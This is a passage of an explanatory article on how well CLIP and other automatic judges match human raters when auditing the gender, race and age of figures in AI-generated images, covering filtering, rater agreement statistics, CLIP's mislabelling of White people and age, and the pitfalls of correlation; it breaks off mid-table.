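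The version with an "uncertain" option is the two-stage procedure of Bansal and colleagues. It did even worse on women, labelling most of those it kept as men. Plain CLIP got 90% of women right, so the embeddings can't be the main problem. The wording of the descriptions ("a person who looks like a woman") is a more likely cause. BLIP-2 failed differently, giving a gender for 63.70% of the usable images and 61.68% of the unusable ones, so a missing answer was almost no indication that an image was unusable.

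### Detecting, removing and cropping

The repair by Lyu and colleagues leaves the choice of gender to CLIP and gives the filtering to models built for detection:

1. Discard the image if a face detector finds no clear face.
2. Draw a box around each person with YOLOv8, an object detector. Discard the image if the second-largest box has more than half the area of the largest.
3. Crop the image to the main person.
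4. Let CLIP choose between the two genders.

This brought the model bias score within 0.53% of the human value for Stable Diffusion XL, 1.23% for Stable Diffusion 3 and 0.47% for Dreamlike. Those figures slightly overstate accuracy, because errors on different prompts can cancel in the average. MiVOLO's model scores were also within 3% of the human values, although its errors per prompt were larger than plain CLIP's for two of the generators. On this stricter per-prompt measure, the repaired CLIP's error corresponds to 2.4 to 3.7 percentage points in the share of women, about half of plain CLIP's.

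Accuracy on usable images rose from 95.45% to 97.13%, or from about 239 mistakes to 147, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the filters and how much from cropping. The filters also discarded about 129 usable images. If CLIP had been getting most of those wrong, the filters alone could account for the whole improvement. Lyu and colleagues also designed the repair after studying errors on these 6,000 images and tested it on the same ones, so it may do slightly worse on new images.

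A filter can also distort group shares if it removes one group more often than another. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* that face detectors vary in performance across skin tones, which can leave underrepresented groups without labels. Suppose a prompt yields 40 images of White people and 10 of Black people, and the detector misses 2% of the White faces and 20% of the Black ones. The share of Black people then falls from 20% to about 17%, even if CLIP labels every remaining image correctly. Researchers can check for this by having people label the discarded images too and comparing the shares with and without them.

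### From several raters to one label

Most studies ask more than one person about each image and take the majority answer. Suppose each rater has a 90% chance of choosing the label that a very large panel would favour, and the raters err independently. The majority of three is then right with probability

$$0.9^3+3\times0.9^2\times0.1=0.972$$

With five raters it is 99.1%. The weak point is the assumption that raters make errors independently. If raters share a habit, such as labeling every figure in a headscarf as Middle Eastern, adding more raters who share it won't help.

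Naik and Nushi had three crowdworkers label each image. They required a special qualification for reliable work and excluded workers who had done badly in a pilot. A label needed at least two matching answers. If all three answers differed, they labeled the image "unclear" and dropped it. This rule is likely to remove more images over race than over gender, because three raters may often all disagree when choosing among seven races, but at least two must agree when gender has only two options.

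Small teams often discuss their disagreements instead. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), a study of occupations in images from DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4, had four annotators with backgrounds in computer science, sociology and media studies, who first labelled the images independently. Discussion helps catch slips, such as an overlooked second person in the background, but when a face is ambiguous, the final label may just reflect the most persuasive annotator's view. The agreement rate from before the discussion is therefore more informative.

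Raters also need a "can't tell" option, since otherwise they have to guess. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (Sun, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) first asked raters whether a video showed a recognisable person, and only then asked for gender and race, with "Other" and "Can't answer" as separate options. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* offered a combined "Other/Unknown" for race, which loses information because a clearly visible Native American woman and a figure in deep shadow get the same label.

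Example images help raters apply the categories in the same way. Naik and Nushi showed their crowdworkers 37 labelled photographs from the FairFace dataset, covering various combinations of race, age and gender. They also tested the FairFace classifier, which was trained on that dataset, against the crowdworkers' labels. Because the crowdworkers had learned from the same dataset where to draw the line between, say, Latino and Middle Eastern, they may have agreed with the classifier more than raters without those examples would have. CLIP had no such advantage, so comparing the two against these labels would favour FairFace.

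Who the raters are can matter. Luo and colleagues list their raters as two Black or African, two White, one Latino, three Chinese, one Malaysian and one Indian. Crowdsourcing gives researchers less control over who does the labeling. In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) recruited American crowdworkers to label skin tone and found that 84.2% were White. The researchers then added twelve people, mostly through personal networks, which lowered the share to 78.2%. They found that raters' own skin tone did not significantly affect how much they agreed, but with so few dark-skinned raters the experiment could easily have missed an effect. Of the 50 computer vision papers they reviewed that used skin tone labels, only nine described the labeling procedure, the disagreement between raters and the resulting distribution of skin tones.

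### Kappa and alpha

The agreement rate between two raters can be high by luck. If both label 90% of images "man" at random, they will agree on 82% of them. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Take two people who label 100 images:

| | Second rater: woman | Second rater: man |
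|---|---|---|
| **First rater: woman** | 20 | 10 |
| **First rater: man** | 10 | 60 |

The two raters agree on 80 of the 100 images, so the observed agreement is $p_o=0.80$. Each says "man" 70% of the time and "woman" 30% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is $p_e=0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.52, which means the raters achieved about half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. This is Cohen's kappa, which is for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to more.

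Krippendorff's alpha approaches the same problem from the side of disagreement. In the form given by *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), it is

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The observed disagreement $D_o$ in the example is 0.20. The expected disagreement $D_e$ is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 200 differ. With 140 "man" and 60 "woman" labels, it is $2\times140\times60/(200\times199)=0.422$. Alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.422 = 0.53, almost the same as kappa.

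Alpha is more useful when some raters skipped some images, or when the labels have an order. On an ordered scale, it can count two labels that are close together as a small disagreement. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) had three people label photographs on the Monk scale, which has ten skin tones from light to dark. Alpha was 0.935, although any two raters chose the same tone only 38.8% of the time. They were within one step of each other 88% of the time.

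That value depends heavily on who was in the photographs. Matias and colleagues picked 100 people for each of the ten tones, so two random labels would usually be far apart, and the expected disagreement, $D_e$, was large. A rough calculation with squared distances, treating every error of more than one step as two steps, gives an observed disagreement of about 0.97 and an expected disagreement of 16.5, so alpha is 0.94. If the same raters had made the same errors on people spread over only three neighbouring tones, the expected disagreement would be about 1.3 and alpha would fall to roughly 0.3.

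Kappa has the same weakness. In *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026), a study of videos from OpenAI's Sora 2, raters agreed on the age band of 89% of the figures, but kappa was only 0.38. The raters had put 88% of the figures between 20 and 30, and the two published values imply that chance alone would give about 82% agreement. An audit should therefore report the agreement rate and the label counts next to kappa or alpha. (For a group that hardly appears, kappa becomes nearly useless.)

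### Why people disagree more about race and skin tone

People agree less on race than on gender in every study that measured both:

| Study | Raters | Kappa, gender | Kappa, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* | 4 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* | 2 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| *SynPAIN* (2025), synthetic faces | 2 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The size of the gap depends on the pictures. *SynPAIN* is a dataset of synthetic faces with and without expressions of pain, and two annotators checked its existing demographic labels. These faces are probably clearer examples of their group than the people a generator produces when the prompt leaves race open. The Sora 2 study attributes its low kappa to many biracial or ethnically ambiguous figures, and it left race out of its analysis.

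One reason for the gap is that two people choosing among seven races have more ways to differ than two people choosing between two genders. Generated figures also tend to have strong conventional signs of gender, such as hair, make-up and clothes, while the visual differences between races are more gradual. Disagreements are concentrated between certain races. When Mucher and colleagues compared labels from two people and Gemini, Fleiss' kappa for the Hispanic category was only 0.463. In 59% of the disagreements about that category the other label was White, and in 33% it was Asian. Luo and colleagues left Hispanic out of their list because people with this label vary too much in appearance. This makes the human labels more consistent, but the audit can't detect whether Hispanic people are missing from the generated images.

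Labeling skin tone instead of race still leaves room for disagreement, because lighting changes how skin looks and people from different places use the scale differently. Schumann and colleagues collected labels from five people in each of five countries (India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana) for 1,515 photographs of 19 people. Raters within each country were very consistent, with reliabilities of 0.86 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but ratings differed systematically between countries. A follow-up on more than 40,000 ordinary photographs also found a clear effect of region. A smaller comparison of professional photographers suggests how large the differences can be. For some pictures, those in India chose tones 3 to 5 and those in the United States chose tones 5 to 7. That comparison is weak evidence, since only three images showed a significant difference and chance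 would produce one or two when testing dozens.

High agreement among raters from one country doesn't show that people elsewhere would give the same labels. Schumann and colleagues recommend at least two raters in each of five regions, for a total of at least ten per image instead of the usual three. For well-lit images, they think one per region is probably enough. Their results concern skin tone and may not carry over exactly to race, but race labels depend even more on local categories.

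Raters may also agree partly because they share an assumption. Barrett and colleagues found that raters agreed more on skin tone when the picture showed a whole face than when it showed only skin. The face gives raters more to go on, but Barrett and colleagues point out that it may also lead them to guess the person's race and pick a tone to match.

### What disagreement does to the judge's score

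If two people give different labels to an image, a judge can match at most one of them. With a human agreement rate of $a$, the judge's average agreement with the two is therefore at most

$$a+\frac{1-a}{2}=\frac{1+a}{2}$$

When people agree on 80% of images, the best possible judge can average only 90% agreement with them. A score of 85% is close to the limit on such images but would be poor for gender, where people almost always agree.

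A majority label raises the limit on how well a judge can agree with human labels, because it averages out some individual errors. Agreement between two people is therefore not a ceiling for a judge tested against a majority. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports a task unrelated to demographics in which four people and an automatic judge rated 168 images. Kappa between pairs of people averaged 0.531. The judge's kappa was between 0.532 and 0.581 with each single person, but 0.729 with the majority label, which was higher than for any pair of people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports the same effect for language models that label texts, where switching from individual people to the majority of three raised alpha by 0.08 on average.

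A judge's agreement with the majority label can't be fairly compared with the agreement between two people. If a paper reports a kappa of 0.75 for the first and 0.70 for the second, it can't conclude that the judge is better than a person, because a third person tested against that majority might also have reached 0.75. Mucher and colleagues made a fair comparison by measuring Gemini against each rater separately. Kappa was 0.786 between their two raters and averaged 0.715 between Gemini and each of them. By that measure, Gemini is somewhat worse at labeling race than another person would be.

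If the judge can only be compared with majority labels, the matching human figure is how well a single rater agrees with the majority. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimates this by repeatedly drawing single raters' answers and comparing them with the pooled answers. This slightly overstates the agreement, because each rater's own answer is part of the pool. Comparing each rater with the majority of the others avoids that problem. Both methods give only an estimate, and a good judge can exceed it.

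Even a majority label is sometimes wrong, which lowers the score of a good judge. Take the three raters from before, whose majority matches a very large panel 97.2% of the time, and a judge that matches the panel on 95% of images. If their errors are independent and there are only two labels, the judge will agree with the majority on

$$0.95\times0.972+0.05\times0.028=92.5\%$$

of images. The test understates the judge by 2.5 points.

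### Leaving out the disputed images

Dropping the images on which people disagree raises the judge's measured agreement with people, usually by an unknown amount, because those images tend to be hard for the judge too. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label each turn of some conversations and found that an automatic judge did much better where the people agreed more, and there is no reason to expect faces to be different.

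Both of the main studies dropped some disputed images. Naik and Nushi excluded images with three-way splits, and Lyu and colleagues counted an image as low quality if their annotators still disagreed after discussion. The low-quality label therefore covered both an empty office and an androgynous face. A test of gender labels should leave out the office but keep the face, because CLIP will have to label many similar faces in an audit.

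One can estimate how much this might matter. Suppose the kappa of 0.86 covers the three main categories, and both annotators used these about as often as the final labels suggest. They then initially disagreed on about 440 images, or roughly 7%. If 200 of those were labeled low quality even though each showed one person, and CLIP would have matched a larger panel on half of them, including all 200 would have lowered its accuracy from 95.45% to 93.8%. The loss could be much larger for race, where people disagree more often.

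Dropping disputed images can also change the group shares. If raters disagree mostly about women with short hair and work clothes, dropping those images lowers the human-labelled share of women, and the judge's accuracy is then measured against a skewed reference. It would be better to keep such images in the test set under a separate label, collect a few more votes on each, and report the judge's accuracy with and without them.

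## How often CLIP and people give the same label

CLIP and human raters usually agree on the gender of a generated figure, and almost always do when one face is clearly visible. They agree much less often on race and age.

In the test by Lyu and colleagues, plain CLIP got the gender right in 95.45% of usable images. Five other published tests compared CLIP with people image by image. Bansal and colleagues ran the earliest. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, checked CLIP before using it to study whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the gender imbalances in its training images. Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023), in *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples*, tested it as a way to catch images that don't match their prompts. More recently, Luo and colleagues compared CLIP with other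 judges for their benchmark, and Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *EquiSteer*, tested the CLIP judge they had used to evaluate their method of the same name for making a generator's output more balanced.

| Test | Generators | Images with human labels | Left out before scoring | Human label | Agreement on gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | minDALL-E, DALL-E mini, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 9 per prompt and generator, for 2 professions and 3 objects | Images without a recognisable person | Majority of 3 | 78–85% |
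| Seshadri and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | 200, including real training images | Images without exactly one face, or with a confidence below 90% | Majority of 7 | 98% |
| Howard and colleagues | Stable Diffusion, explicit prompts | 1,200 | Poor matches to the prompt, unreadable gender | One label per image | About 97% |
| Luo and colleagues | Not named | 1,000, balanced across groups | Nothing mentioned | 10 annotators, cross-checked | 87.2% |
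| Gaintseva and colleagues | SDXL, SANA-1.5 | 200 for gender | Images marked "uncertain" | 2 annotators, compared separately | 97–100% |

### Gender

The early result of 78–85% probably understates what CLIP can do, because some of the images were poor. Bansal and colleagues had people count the images that showed a recognisable person and fitted the prompt. For plain prompts about doctors and police officers, an average of 8.5 out of 9 images from DALL-E mini and Stable Diffusion passed, but only 4 out of 9 from minDALL-E did. The agreement rate isn't broken down by generator, so the effect of the poor images is unknown.

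The wording of the judge's descriptions probably also lowered agreement with human raters, since the same procedure did far worse than plain CLIP on women when Lyu and colleagues tried it on newer images.

The 98% reported by Seshadri and colleagues means CLIP matched the majority of raters on about 196 of 200 pictures. With so few pictures, the true rate could plausibly be from 95% to 99%. The raters agreed closely with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.948. The two filters had also removed most of the hard cases.

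The gender shares in the same study provide another check on CLIP. For the prompt "A photo of the face of a programmer", CLIP labelled 0.2% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's usable images as women. If it had mislabelled 5% of the men in these images, that share would have been around 5% even if every programmer was a man. So CLIP hardly ever mistook a male programmer for a woman. It could still have labelled some female programmers as men, which would also lower the share.

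Howard and colleagues generated sets of images that were as similar as possible except for the race and gender named in the prompt. People examined 100 images for each combination of six races and two genders. They couldn't make out the gender in 5.2% of them, typically because the figure was facing away. For the remaining 1,138, CLIP chose between "A male person" and "A female person". It recognised 95% of the 549 men and 99% of the 589 women, so it labelled about 27 men as women and 6 women as men. In the test by Lyu and colleagues, CLIP did worse on women, so an audit can't assume in advance which gender CLIP will mislabel more often.

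This 97% agreement is less impressive because CLIP helped select the images. Howard and colleagues kept only images with a high enough CLIP similarity to their captions, then used CLIP again to choose the best ones. The captions named the gender, so an image that CLIP would label as a different gender was less likely to reach the test.

The test also doesn't show whether CLIP can find faulty images, which is what it was meant to do. Only about 37 of the 1,200 images showed the opposite gender to the one in the prompt. A method that always gave the gender in the prompt, without using the image, would also have matched people on about 97% of the images, but it would have found none of the faulty ones. Evaluating CLIP for this purpose requires knowing how many of the faulty images it found.

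Luo and colleagues tested five other judges on the same images as CLIP. All five are models that can answer questions about a picture, and the last is a version of InternVL with extra training on FairFace photographs. The table gives the percentage of images on which each judge matched the human label:

| Attribute | CLIP | BLIP-2 | MiniCPM-V-2 | MiniCPM-V-2.5 | InternVL | InternVL, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
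| Sex | 87.2 | 97.4 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Race | 71.4 | 77.1 | 88.5 | 78.9 | 74.3 | 98.6 |
| Age | 37.9 | 69.6 | 32.4 | 61.5 | 82.1 | 95.2 |
| Average | 65.5 | 81.4 | 73.0 | 80.1 | 85.5 | 97.9 |

CLIP got the sex of about one in eight figures wrong. Ambiguous pictures can't explain these errors, because three other automatic judges matched the human annotators on every figure. Other people in the image may have affected CLIP's labels, whereas the annotators labelled only the main person. Luo and colleagues rejected the FairFace classifier because it confuses the main person with people in the background, an objection that also applies to CLIP. This explanation is hard to check because they don't state which version of CLIP or which descriptions they used. The comparison was published in 2026, but *BIGbench* (2024) already contains the same results for CLIP and BLIP-2.

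Gaintseva and colleagues found the highest agreement on gender, even though their prompts, such as "A photo of a nurse", didn't mention it. CLIP matched their two annotators on 98% and 97% of the images from SDXL, and on all of those from SANA-1.5, but this comparison used only 100 images per generator. On about 1,600 images per generator, CLIP also matched the labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, 98.4% and 99.7% of the time.

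### Why the results for gender vary

Some causes of this spread are well established because researchers changed one thing while keeping the images the same. Lyu and colleagues showed that filters raise the agreement rate and that poorly chosen descriptions lower it.

CLIP also labels gender more accurately when the face is clearly visible, at least in real photographs. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues measured 94.1% accuracy on a set of everyday photographs showing the full face, but only 72.4% when the images were cropped to the area around the eyes. Nearly all the additional errors were on women, whom CLIP labelled correctly only 49.8% of the time, compared with 97.7% for men. At those rates, CLIP would label about 26% of the people as women in a set that was half women. A classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings of the eye region reached 79.9% accuracy and did slightly better on women than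 on men, so the embeddings contained more information about gender than CLIP could extract by matching them to written descriptions.

CLIP's score also depends on the mix of men and women in the images. With the error rates from Lyu and colleagues, CLIP would score 97% on a set of men, 90% on a set of women and 94% on an even mix. It can therefore score differently on images of engineers than on images of nurses.

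Explicit prompts, image quality and the version of CLIP may also affect agreement, but none of these tests isolates their effects. A generator given the word "female" probably adds conventional signs such as long hair or make-up, which would make gender easier for CLIP to classify. Newer generators draw clearer faces, which may partly explain why Gaintseva and colleagues found much higher agreement than Bansal and colleagues. The two teams also used different descriptions, prompts and raters, which could account for some of the difference.

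### Race

Bansal and colleagues avoided racial categories and had CLIP label skin as light or dark. Its labels matched people's on 67–78% of the images, and the researchers decided not to use it for skin colour. This was sensible, because a judge that always gave the same answer for a profession could have been right on every image of a doctor or police officer made from a plain prompt. According to the human labels, each generator gave all its doctors the same skin colour on those prompts, and did the same for its police officers.

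CLIP's 71.4% in the test by Luo and colleagues looks better because they used four races (White, Black, East Asian and South Asian). But Gaintseva and colleagues used five (White, Black, Asian, Indian and Latino) and found that CLIP matched people on only about half of the images.

The test covered eight occupations. Half of the images came from the unmodified generators and half from the same generators with EquiSteer. Two annotators labelled 100 images per generator for each of three attributes: gender, race and eyeglasses. They worked independently and didn't know whether an image was made with EquiSteer or how CLIP had labelled it. Labelling the full collection would have required about 20,000 labels from each annotator, so GPT-4o labelled about 1,600 images per generator and attribute instead.

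Where the table gives two percentages, they are for the first and second annotator, in that order. The last column shows the group that CLIP recognised least often, with GPT-4o's labels taken as correct.

| Generator and attribute | Kappa between annotators | CLIP and each annotator | GPT-4o and each annotator | CLIP and GPT-4o, larger set | Least recognised group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, gender | 0.979 | 98% / 97% | 100% / 99% | 98.4% | Men, 98% |
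| SDXL, race | 0.711 | 54% / 53% | 95% / 83% | 59.5% | White, 26% |
| SDXL, eyeglasses | 0.978 | 68% / 69% | 98% / 99% | 67.8% | With glasses, 48% |
| SDXL, age | – | – | – | 71.7% | Young, 50% |
| SANA, gender | 1.000 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 99.7% | Women, 99% |
| SANA, race | 0.731 | 48% / 55% | 95% / 86% | 45.7% | White, 5% |
| SANA, eyeglasses | 1.000 | 88% / 88% | 100% / 100% | 87.1% | With glasses, 79% |
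| SANA, age | – | – | – | 73.1% | Young, 51% |

Race is hard to judge partly because racial categories overlap in appearance. The annotators agreed with each other on the race of only 79% of the SDXL images and 80% of the SANA images, so no judge could have averaged more than about 90% agreement with them. GPT-4o came close to that limit, while CLIP barely exceeded 50%, so most of CLIP's disagreement with people comes from its own errors.

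The larger comparison even left out many of the hard cases. GPT-4o marked almost a fifth of the images as uncertain for race, and Gaintseva and colleagues dropped these before calculating the 59.5% and 45.7%. CLIP also did badly on eyeglasses, which the annotators hardly ever disagreed about, so it can miss things that are obvious to people.

CLIP's errors on race mostly affected White people. It labelled only 26% of them as White in SDXL's images and 5% in SANA's, and often labelled the rest Latino or Asian. Radford and colleagues had found a milder form of this weakness in real photographs.

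This makes the agreement rate depend heavily on how many White people the images show. The annotators labelled 68% of the people in SDXL's ordinary images as White, compared with 16% in the images made with EquiSteer. If CLIP recognised 26% of White people in both halves, it must have labelled roughly 73% of the others correctly to reach its overall rate of about 54%. Agreement would then be about 66% on the EquiSteer images. On the ordinary images, which are the kind that most audits examine, it would be about 41%, lower than the 68% that CLIP would have scored by labelling everyone "White".

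These errors also distorted the main result of the study. Gaintseva and colleagues measured racial imbalance as the average distance between each race's share and an equal share of 20%:

$$\Delta=\frac15\sum_{c}|r_c-0.2|$$

Here $r_c$ is the share of race $c$. EquiSteer reduced the imbalance in SDXL's images by 65% (from 0.243 to 0.085) as measured with GPT-4o's labels, but by only 35% (from 0.145 to 0.095) with CLIP's. CLIP had labelled many White people as other races, which made the original images look more diverse than they were and left less imbalance to reduce.

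Gaintseva and colleagues conclude that their CLIP results generally understate how well EquiSteer works. That is true for race on both generators, but for age on SANA, the reduction is slightly larger when measured with CLIP (76%) than with GPT-4o (74%). The direction of the error also depends on the generator, because CLIP would overstate the imbalance if a generator produced too few White people to begin with.

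### Why CLIP mislabels White people

An experiment with blended portraits suggests a possible cause. In *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022) used photographs from the Chicago Face Database to gradually turn the faces of people who identified as Asian, Black or Latino into the faces of people who identified as White. They made 1,000 series of 21 images for each of six combinations of race and gender. CLIP then chose between two descriptions, such as "a photo of a Black person" and "a photo of a White person".

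The table gives the percentage of images for which CLIP chose the minority label when the minority face made up 75%, 50% or 25% of the blend:

| Faces blended | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian and White women | 98.6 | 89.1 | 52.7 |
| Black and White women | 97.6 | 69.7 | 18.6 |
| Latina and White women | 92.2 | 75.8 | 50.3 |
| Asian and White men | 84.4 | 47.2 | 11.1 |
| Black and White men | 96.5 | 53.8 | 10.8 |
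| Latino and White men | 77.4 | 45.2 | 19.9 |

At the midpoint of the blends, CLIP favored the minority label for all three groups of women. Among men, it did so only for blends of Black and White faces, and by a small margin. Wolfe and colleagues interpret this as hypodescent, the social convention of assigning people of mixed descent to the minority group.

The midpoint result is not conclusive, because an image that the blending software places halfway between two faces may not look halfway to a person. The results for women at 25% are more striking, because CLIP chose "Asian" or "Latina" about half the time even though three quarters of the blend came from a White woman.

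Earlier psychological experiments found the same tendency in people, and it was stronger for men's faces than for women's. Duke Today's *How People Perceive Multiracial Faces Isn't Always So Black and White* (2023) describes research showing that it also depends on the viewer. CLIP's agreement with people on ambiguous faces may therefore depend on which people label them.

As the faces changed, CLIP's similarity score for the minority description changed considerably, but its score for "White" stayed almost constant, much like the score for "person" with no race mentioned. Across the six combinations, the correlation between the "White" and "person" scores was 0.60 to 0.82, compared with 0.11 to 0.40 for the minority descriptions. CLIP seems to treat White as the default, so the label depends mainly on whether the minority description scores higher than the nearly constant "White" score.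 If the "White" score is slightly too low, CLIP will mislabel many White people.

Adding more races to the list would then make the problem worse. Suppose each alternative description independently has a 20% chance of outscoring "White" on a White person's face. CLIP would label 80% of White people as White if there were one alternative, but only $0.8^4=41\%$ if there were four. No one has proven that this explains the results for generated images. Wolfe and colleagues used a smaller version of CLIP than Gaintseva and colleagues, and gave it only two of the races at a time.

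A mixed-race label isn't an easy solution either. In the series that blended Black and White men, "mixed race" was the highest-scoring label at the intermediate steps. But its similarity to the images rose with the proportion of the Black face instead of peaking in the middle, so a high score did not really indicate a mixture.

CLIP's race scores may also be linked to how pleasant an image seems. In the blends of Black and White faces, images that CLIP associated more with words like "grief", "poverty" and "prison" than with words like "love" and "peace" also tended to score higher for "Black" (the correlation was 0.48 for men and 0.41 for women). If this also happens with whole scenes, a gloomy background could affect the race label. An audit that compares pictures of "a poor person" and "a rich person" should check for this, since a difference in race labels could come from CLIP rather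 than the generator.

Agreement on race depends on more than the number of labels. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, CLIP reached 95.3% with four races much like those Luo and colleagues used, on cropped faces from prompts that named the race. The cropping, the explicit prompts and a different version of CLIP may all have helped. Neither test included Latino, one of the labels that CLIP often gave to White people in the *EquiSteer* images.

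### Age

CLIP's worst result is for age. Luo and colleagues used three broad bands (up to 30, 31 to 60, and over 60), and CLIP chose the right one for only 37.9% of the images. If the three bands were equally common, guessing would have been right about 33% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance, makes the differences between attributes clearer. With equally common groups, it would be

$$\kappa_{\text{age}}=\frac{0.379-0.333}{1-0.333}=0.07$$

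for age, compared with 0.62 for race and 0.74 for sex.

The fine-tuned InternVL got 95.2% of the ages right, so the pictures were clear enough to judge age from. Like CLIP, MiniCPM-V-2 did poorly on age. It scored 32.4%, no better than guessing, even though it did well on sex and race. A model that put almost everyone in the same age band would get a similar score.

In the test by Gaintseva and colleagues, CLIP did better on age than on race. It matched GPT-4o's age labels 71.7% of the time for SDXL and 73.1% for SANA, but labelled as young only about half of the people GPT-4o did. The test had no human labels for age. Gaintseva and colleagues had checked GPT-4o against people on gender, race and eyeglasses, but as MiniCPM-V-2 shows, success on those attributes doesn't guarantee that a model judges age well.

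Age is also awkward to test because the bands divide a continuous scale at arbitrary points. People aged 29 and 31 look much the same, but they get different labels under Luo and colleagues' bands. Narrow bands can therefore produce low agreement even when a judge estimates age fairly well. Suppose the perceived ages in a set of images are spread evenly from 0 to 90, and a judge's estimates are off by five or six years on average (a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of seven years). The judge would choose the same band as people for about 88% of images with three 30-year bands, but for only about 55% with nine ten-year bands.

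This probably explains some of the errors on FairFace photographs, which are labeled using nine mostly narrow age bands. The classifier that Radford and colleagues trained on FairFace's labels avoided most of CLIP's errors in classifying White faces by race, but far fewer of its errors in classifying them by age.

Arbitrary borders between age bands can't explain the 37.9%, though, because those bands were very broad. The descriptions may be the cause, since "young" has to cover both a baby and a 29-year-old, and a single phrase may fit neither well. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar problem when their list had no label for children.

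Another possible reason is that captions seldom state a person's age, which would have given CLIP few examples to learn it from. This is conjecture, but researchers could test it. If it is right, CLIP should be better at recognising children and old people than at telling a 25-year-old from a 45-year-old, because captions often contain words like "baby", "boy" and "grandmother".

A single agreement rate doesn't show which kinds of mistakes CLIP makes. Labelling a 29-year-old "over 60" lowers the rate no more than labelling them "31 to 60". A test of age should therefore include a table of how often CLIP chose each age band for people in each human-labelled band. This would show whether CLIP's mistakes are mostly near the borders between bands or whether it puts nearly everyone in the same band.

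## What a high correlation with human raters shows

An audit that needs only each group's share of the images can tolerate some wrong labels, so researchers often check whether the judge's shares correlate with human raters' shares across prompts. Naik and Nushi found much-cited correlations of about 0.9 and above, but their judge was FairFace, so these results are not evidence about CLIP. If CLIP were tested the same way, it would be easy to read too much into a high correlation, because a judge that mislabels a quarter of all images can still reach 0.94.

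### The correlations for FairFace

Naik and Nushi compared FairFace's labels with the crowdworkers' majority labels. They kept only images in which both a Microsoft image-analysis service and FairFace detected people, so the results don't cover images in which FairFace finds no face.

| Group | Occupations, DALL-E 2 | Occupations, Stable Diffusion v1 | Personality traits, DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
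| Gender | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Black | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Age 18–40 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Age 40–60 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The other races and the youngest and oldest age groups are missing because they appeared too rarely to test.

Naik and Nushi used CLIP only to compare countries, by measuring the distance between average embeddings. The distance between DALL-E 2's default wedding images and those for a named country was 0.02 for the United States and 0.21 for Ethiopia. They did not check these distances, which involve no labels of gender, race or age, against human judgements.

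Naik and Nushi don't name the correlation coefficient or the unit of analysis. It is probably Pearson's correlation between two lists of shares, with one pair per occupation or trait. They also correlate their generated images with US labour statistics, which requires shares because labour statistics contain no labels for single images.

The two age bands should count as one piece of evidence. If nearly everyone in the images is between 18 and 60, the share aged 40–60 is roughly 100% minus the share aged 18–40. An occupation that is ten points above average on one is then about ten points below average on the other. This happens in both the judge's labels and the human labels, so the two bands have about the same correlation. In the table, the correlation for occupations is 0.95 in both bands for DALL-E 2 and 0.91 in both for Stable Diffusion.

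Small differences between correlations also mean little. With about 43 occupations, a measured correlation of 0.87 is compatible with a true value from about 0.77 to 0.93, so a correlation of 0.89 for Stable Diffusion's images does not show that FairFace recognises White people better in them than in DALL-E 2's.

### What Pearson's correlation measures

Let $x_i$ be the human-labelled share for prompt $i$, $y_i$ the judge's share, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ their averages over all prompts. Pearson's correlation is

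$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

The numerator is large when prompts with an above-average human share also have an above-average judged share. The denominator scales the result to lie between −1 and 1.

The correlation is 1 whenever the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, whatever its slope or height. Suppose human raters label 10%, 50% and 90% of the images for three prompts as women, while CLIP labels 40%, 50% and 60% as women. The correlation is 1, although CLIP is off by 30 points on two of the three prompts.

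Medical researchers had the same problem when they compared new instruments with established ones. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, called using correlation for this purpose misleading. Their objection is especially strong for group shares, because a judge's ordinary errors tend to put its shares on a straight line when they are plotted against the human raters' shares.

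### How a judge that is often wrong reaches 0.94

Suppose a prompt's images have a human-labelled share $p$ of women. The judge's share has two parts, the women it recognises and the men it mislabels. If its error rates are the same for every prompt, the expected share is

$$\text{judged share}=\text{sensitivity}\times p+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-p)$$

Collecting the terms in $p$ gives

$$\text{judged share}=(1-\text{specificity})+(\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1)\times p$$

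This is a straight line. Take a judge that recognises 80% of women (sensitivity 0.8) and 70% of men (specificity 0.7). Its line starts at 0.3 and has a slope of 0.5:

| Women according to people | Women according to the judge | Error in points |
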